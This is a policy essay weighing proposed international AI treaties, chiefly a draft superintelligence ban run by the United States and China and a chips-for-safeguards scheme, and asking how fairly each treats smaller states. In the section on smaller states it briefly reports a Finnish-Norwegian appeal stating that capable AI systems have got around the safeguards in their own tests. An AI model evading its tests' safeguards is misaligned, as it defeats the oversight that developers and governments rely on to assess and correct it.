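The United States and China lead in AI, and so far they have agreed to little beyond talks. Their September summit set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents but produced no major breakthroughs (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also planned to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In late November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not make major military decisions without humans, but Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how this would work (2026, *Trump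 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). At the United Nations in September, Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Researchers have written the only detailed drafts, and no government has adopted one. The drafts still matter because diplomats in a hurry may borrow from whatever text exists, and because smaller states can object more easily before a great power has committed to the wording.

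### A ban run by two governments

The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns against developing superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Every party, including the United States and China, would promise not to build it.

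Nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will be before training it, so the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years. Parties must keep any larger group of chips in a declared facility and admit inspectors.

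An Executive Council runs the agreement. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. The council appoints the head of the technical staff, approves surprise inspections, settles disputes and can amend the treaty without anyone else's agreement. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the council can ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues say that this arrangement reflects "underlying geopolitical realities" and that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments have to approve changes. They expect the council to admit other states that have great power or some special leverage over AI.

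A training run in the middle band needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, whichever country it takes place in. Either inspector may refuse.

The draft is much harsher on states that stay out. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. By default, parties refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. They also need authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. If there is credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence, a party may respond with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the attack is measured.

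A party may leave on twelve months' notice, on the same grounds as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But before leaving, it must surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. It remains open to attack if it later tries to build superintelligence.

### Chips in return for safeguards

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would sell state-of-the-art AI chips only to countries that take part in a new international AI agency and comply with its safeguards. A country that lost access could regain it by complying. The agreement would not restrict small-scale computing.

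The proposal doesn't need many members to work, because most steps in making advanced chips depend on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects many states to join because they worry about dangerous AI or don't want competitors to undercut their own regulations. He adds that once the regime exists, states will want to keep their access to chips "whether they initially agreed with it or not". Belfield counts this go-it-alone power as an advantage.

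Belfield concedes that critics may accuse the agreement, like the NPT, of unfairly dividing states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He mentions Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large buyers that might resent it. He replies that American export controls already restrict chip sales worldwide, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way back in. This is a fair point about countries the controls already shut out, but it doesn't apply to a country that can buy chips now and would lose them by refusing to take part.

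### How the drafts compare with the NPT

| | NPT | Superintelligence ban | Secure Chips Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt from the main limit | Five states | No state, but existing models stay in use | No state by name; suppliers decide who may buy |
| Who can amend it | A majority of parties, including the five and the IAEA's board members | The United States and China | Not specified |
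| What outsiders lose | Nuclear supplies without inspection | AI chips, chip-making machines and possibly ordinary chips | The newest AI chips |
| What leaving involves | Three months' notice and a statement of reasons | Twelve months' notice and surrender of large groups of chips | Loss of access to new chips |

The ban would require the great powers to stop from the first day too, whereas the NPT only commits the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate about stopping, which is what non-nuclear-weapon states have complained about most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. A critic who objects to the NPT because five states keep the bomb can't make quite the same objection to the ban.

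The ban still has something like the NPT's cut-off date. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than the draft allows, and their owners could keep using them. A country that had trained none could not catch up while the limit lasted. The inequality is milder than with nuclear weapons, because companies sell access to their models and let anyone download some of them. But models have improved a great deal since the draft appeared in November 2025, so a freeze today would preserve a larger American and Chinese lead.

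The draft ban gives its leading states more control than the NPT does. An NPT amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. Under the draft ban, Washington and Beijing could together change everyone else's duties, and a party that disliked the change could only complain or leave. By signing, a small state would consent both to the text and to any changes the two governments later agreed on.

The Secure Chips Agreement is closer to the NPT, which also makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards. Belfield pairs it with a project in which the United States and its allies would train the most powerful models together, and he thinks the agency would probably start without China. Together, these proposals seem to allow only a few countries to train the most powerful models. A small country could pass every inspection and buy its chips but still have no part in the joint project.

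### A country with no frontier developer

Suppose a country of ten million people has no company that trains the most powerful models. Its hospitals, banks and weather service run AI on 2,000 chips in a national data centre. The United States and China are about to start the ban. They offer the country a steady supply of chips if it signs and threaten to cut off new chips if it refuses.

A smaller state's alternative to signing an AI agreement depends partly on how it buys chips now. A country that is neither a close ally of the United States nor an adversary can usually buy them, but on terms that Washington can change. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that let 18 allies and partners buy advanced chips freely but capped most other countries at roughly 50,000 each through 2027. Four months later, a new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

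Refusing wouldn't leave the country without AI. Developers have published the weights, or learned numbers, of many capable models, and anyone with suitable chips can run them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall these models. The country could also rent chips in member states or use their models over the internet, although Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties could block both.

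The country's own chips would slowly run out. If a quarter of them fail or become useless each year, it would have about 630 left after four years. This would matter less under a ban, because old models fall behind more slowly when nobody can train much better ones. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the best models would keep improving while the country's chips aged. Belfield argues that states therefore can't avoid the agreement by stockpiling, because each generation of chips is soon out of date.

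To apply the tests, suppose AI is now worth $10 billion a year to the country. If it joins the ban and accepts the limits and inspections, AI will be worth $9 billion. If it refuses and loses its supply of chips, AI will be worth $3 billion. The ban also reduces the danger from superintelligence. Since the country couldn't have built superintelligence itself, it gets nearly all of this safety whether or not it joins. The table shows the results for three estimates of what that safety is worth to the country, in billions of dollars a year.

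| Value of the added safety | No treaty | Treaty, and the country joins | Treaty, and the country refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| 20 | 10 | 29 | 23 |

The country does 6 better by joining than by refusing in every row, so we can't tell from its signature which row it is in. If the safety is worth nothing, it joins and ends up 1 worse off than with no treaty. If the safety is worth 4, it gains 3 by joining but would lose 3 by refusing, so the proposal mixes an offer with a threat. If the safety is worth 20, the country ends up 13 better off even if it refuses, and the proposal looks like a pure offer. Whether the great powers are threatening the country seems to depend on how dangerous AI is, and governments disagree about that.

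This comparison is too favorable to the great powers, though, because the safety they provide to everyone offsets the harm they do by withholding chips. We can isolate that harm by comparing the treaty with an otherwise identical one that doesn't withhold chips. Refusing that treaty would be worth 10 plus the value of the safety. Withholding chips therefore makes refusing worth 7 less in every row, so on this predictive baseline it is a threat however dangerous AI turns out to be.

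On a moral baseline, the question is whether the country had a right to buy the chips. A shopkeeper may turn away a customer, but it is different if every shopkeeper in town agrees to turn him away until he joins their club. Members of the World Trade Organization have also promised not to ban most exports to one another, except to protect essential security interests. The best argument for withholding chips is that large numbers of them are dangerous if nobody can check how their owner uses them. That justifies refusing to sell to a country that won't admit inspectors, but not to one that admits them and rejects a council run by two governments.

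### Who would have a say

Everyone alive has much the same stake in avoiding extinction, so Christiano's standard of fair bargaining would give countries influence roughly in proportion to their populations. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people and would start with all the seats on the council, while India, the most populous country, would have none. The Netherlands might bargain its way in, because a Dutch company is the only one that makes a machine needed to produce the most advanced chips. Nigeria has more than ten times as many people as the Netherlands but no comparable leverage.

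The timing of the talks could make this worse. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global rules may be politically possible only in a crisis. The draft leaves many definitions and inspection methods to technical annexes. In a crisis, governments might have days to read them, and a foreign ministry with one AI specialist would have to trust experts from the countries that wrote them.

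Christiano's exception for efficient decision-making works better here than for the NPT's five vetoes, because AI changes so fast. But the draft already lets the head of the technical staff, in an emergency, change the limits on training immediately for up to thirty days, so the council could wait for a wider vote before making a change permanent.

### What members would be exposed to

Suppose a smaller state joins the agreement and wants to train a medical model in its own language. The run would take 10²³ FLOP, or about ten weeks on sixteen H100s. The American inspector could withhold approval during a tariff dispute, or the Chinese inspector could do so because a minister had visited Taiwan. The draft doesn't limit the grounds for refusal, and the state can appeal only to the council, where the inspector's own government has a veto.

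This clause fails Pettit's test badly, because the country can trace its loss to the will of one foreign government that it doesn't control. American companies would face a Chinese veto too, but Washington could respond by blocking a Chinese project. The small country couldn't retaliate this way because it would have no inspector of its own.

The council's collective powers are somewhat less worrying. It could order surprise inspections, limit the world's production of AI chips and, if engineers build the means, remotely disable chips when it can't verify how their owners are using them. Both members would have to agree each time, so their rivalry would often protect other states. But either member could also block a surprise inspection of its own data centres.

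Joining might still leave the country less exposed than it is now. The United States can already tighten its export controls unilaterally, whereas the draft creates a presumption that members may buy chips from one another. In return, the country would give China a new power over its research. By Lovett's measure, the first change would be a gain and the second a loss, and which is larger would depend on how much medium-sized training the country does.

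### The price of leaving

Leaving the agreement would be worse for a country than never having joined. A country that refused from the start would probably keep its 2,000 chips for as long as they lasted, but one that joined and left would have to give them up. If AI were then worth only $1 billion a year to it, leaving would cost it $8 billion a year, compared with $6 billion for refusing at the start. Leaving would cost even more if the country's secure supply of chips had led it to rely on AI in more of its hospitals and schools.

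The same clause applies to the United States and China, but nobody could force either country to hand over its data centres. Scher and colleagues mention one possible solution, in which each country installs switches that let the other permanently shut down its chips. That would restrain the strongest members more effectively than any notice period.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a five-year term for such agreements. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could withdraw earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred.

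Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took that long. He imagines a country outside the agreement suddenly buying enough chips to catch up, so that the signatories need time to stay ahead of it. This exit right is meant for states that could join a race. A country with no frontier developer would have little use for it, though it might want to leave if the council treated it badly.

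Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. He also expects signatories to press other states to join. Small states might then join under pressure and, because nearly everyone had joined, lose the right to leave before the term ended. The five-year limit makes this much less alarming than it would be in a permanent treaty.

### Whether danger justifies pressure

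The case for pressing states to join begins with the danger that a superintelligence could kill people all over the world, wherever it is built. Nobody has a right to put the rest of the world at risk of death without asking, so a government that threatens to stop such a project takes nothing its builders were entitled to. Preventing a catastrophe of this size is also a morally mandatory aim, so on Christiano's account a state needs an adequate reason to stay out.

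Restraint by only a few states might not last. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that each side needs enough confidence that the other is also holding back. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries, without worldwide enforcement, would probably gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. Scher and colleagues therefore want to bring in nearly every state, with benefits where possible and sanctions where necessary.

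A government can reply that reasonable people disagree about the danger. Scher and colleagues themselves report that experts' estimates vary. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task, while most put it lower. A government that thinks the risk is 1 per cent is in a very different position from one that denies that humans are warming the planet. Finke expects some disagreement to continue even among the signatories.

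But a state isn't entitled to build superintelligence just because it thinks the risk is low. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. A government would have to think the risk was close to zero before it could say that imposing it on others was harmless, and few experts are that confident.

The argument from expected deaths gives great weight to unlikely disasters, but a treaty could cause some of those too. Two governments that controlled the world's supply of computing might use that control to entrench themselves for generations. Scher and colleagues admit that the machinery they propose could be misused by authoritarian rulers, but they think an uncontrolled race would be more likely to end in tyranny. A small state could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion, or accept the ban but think a different council would serve just as well.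 Poor countries may also lose more than rich ones from slower progress in medicine and farming.

Reasonable disagreement is therefore a much stronger reason to let a state reject a particular treaty than to let it do what the treaty is meant to prevent. Other states may press a country to keep large groups of chips under inspection, even if it doubts the danger, because everyone would be harmed if it were wrong. They have a much weaker case for pressing it to accept American and Chinese control over amendments, disputes and medium-sized research. A country endangers nobody by staying out of the treaty if it has no large group of chips and lets inspectors confirm this.

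The draft's rules on force don't draw this line clearly. The draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. Read literally, this would cover an outsider that spent ten weeks training a medical model on sixteen chips. An attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and the council would review it afterwards. But it would be unwise to rely on that review, because the two governments most likely to have ordered the attack would conduct it.

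International law would give some protection to a state that didn't join, since a treaty can't impose duties on a state without its consent. The draft bases its use of force on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training a model is an armed attack. If a great power threatened to bomb a country unless it signed, the Vienna Convention would probably make that country's consent void.

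If any member could leave the treaty and start building superintelligence at once, the others would have to prepare for that, and the treaty might only postpone the race. But if leaving is too difficult, membership stops being evidence of consent. A treaty can address both problems by separating membership in the institution from the ban on building superintelligence. A state could then leave the council's authority and keep its inspected chips, provided it stayed under an inspection agreement with some other body. It still would not be free to build superintelligence, but it had no right to do that before it joined.

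### What smaller states have said

In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It says that capable AI systems have recently got around the safeguards in their own tests. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including those of Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 21 countries and the European Commission by the next day.

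These leaders asked for mandatory safety tests, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee the most powerful models, as Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The burden would fall first on the companies that build such models, most of them American or Chinese. The researchers' drafts focus much more on keeping chips away from outsiders.

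Access to AI also matters to governments that want stronger controls. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (9 November 2026) says that advanced AI should be safe and secure but also "widely available to all". At the Paris meeting, governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and warn one another about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026).

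If Finland later joined a treaty that required such tests, its own campaign would be good evidence that it had joined for its own reasons. But the campaign wouldn't show that it supported every clause, since a government can ask for a UN-backed institution without wanting a council of two.

Poorer countries have had less influence on the debate. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes governments of the Global South as watching "from the sidelines" while American companies win the right to police themselves. This is one commentator's judgment, and some of those governments may be saying more in private. But if it is broadly right, future drafters would have the most trouble finding out the views of the states with the least bargaining power.

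Smaller states have one kind of leverage that doesn't depend on chips, which is access to their markets. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) urges every country to shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. The institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Iceland would achieve little by doing this alone, but twenty countries and the European Union together could cost a company enough to make its government listen, provided they were willing to go without the company's products for a while.

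### Changes that would make the terms fairer

The strongest states could accept limits first. Under a revised draft, the United States and China would stop their largest training runs and admit each other's inspectors before asking anyone else to sign. They would have time to do this if Scher and colleagues are right that other developers would need a couple of years to catch up. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is a partial precedent because it required the leading naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Going first would also avoid another open-ended promise like Article VI of the NPT, but it wouldn't change who controlled the chips afterwards.

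Suppliers could sell chips to any country that admits inspectors, whether or not it has signed. This would remove the threat from the worked example. If inspections lowered the country's payoff by 1, refusing the treaty would be worth 9 plus the value of the safety, the same as joining, so its signature would then be evidence of what it thought of the treaty. Suppliers would lose a way to recruit members. But a country that keeps its chips under inspection is doing most of what its neighbours need from it, so a few more refusals would matter less than under the NPT.

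A fixed term with renewal would let governments reconsider as they learn more about the danger, and would stop one generation from binding the next. It would also let small states keep the bargaining power that the NPT's parties gave up in 1995. But Finke mentions a variation in which a chosen group of signatories could move the agreement to its next phase. If that group were the great powers, the other states would lose most of these benefits. He also warns that companies might spend the last months before expiry preparing for a race.

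More governments could take part in writing and running the treaty. On one possible path in the draft, Washington and Beijing begin alone and other countries join using existing reporting forms, much as the superpowers drafted the NPT and then presented it in Geneva. Instead, each region could elect members to the council, and permanent amendments could require a large majority of the parties. The two great powers would probably insist on a veto over anything that relaxed the ban, and other countries could accept that, since its purpose would be to keep the ban in place. Those countries have much less reason to accept a veto over who hears a complaint or whether a hospital may train a model. Wider participation would improve the bargaining and reduce domination, but it would also slow decisions.

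Finally, the treaty could penalise only dangerous conduct. A country would face sanctions for hiding a large data centre or starting a banned training run, but not for declining to sign or for voting against the great powers. An inspector who blocked a permitted project would have to name the risk, and a body outside the council would hear the appeal. This would do more than any other change to stop the great powers from using the treaty in unrelated disputes. Someone would still have to decide what counts as dangerous. The UN already backs an independent scientific panel on AI, which could publish findings before a penalty took effect, but neither great power has agreed to be bound by such a panel's findings.
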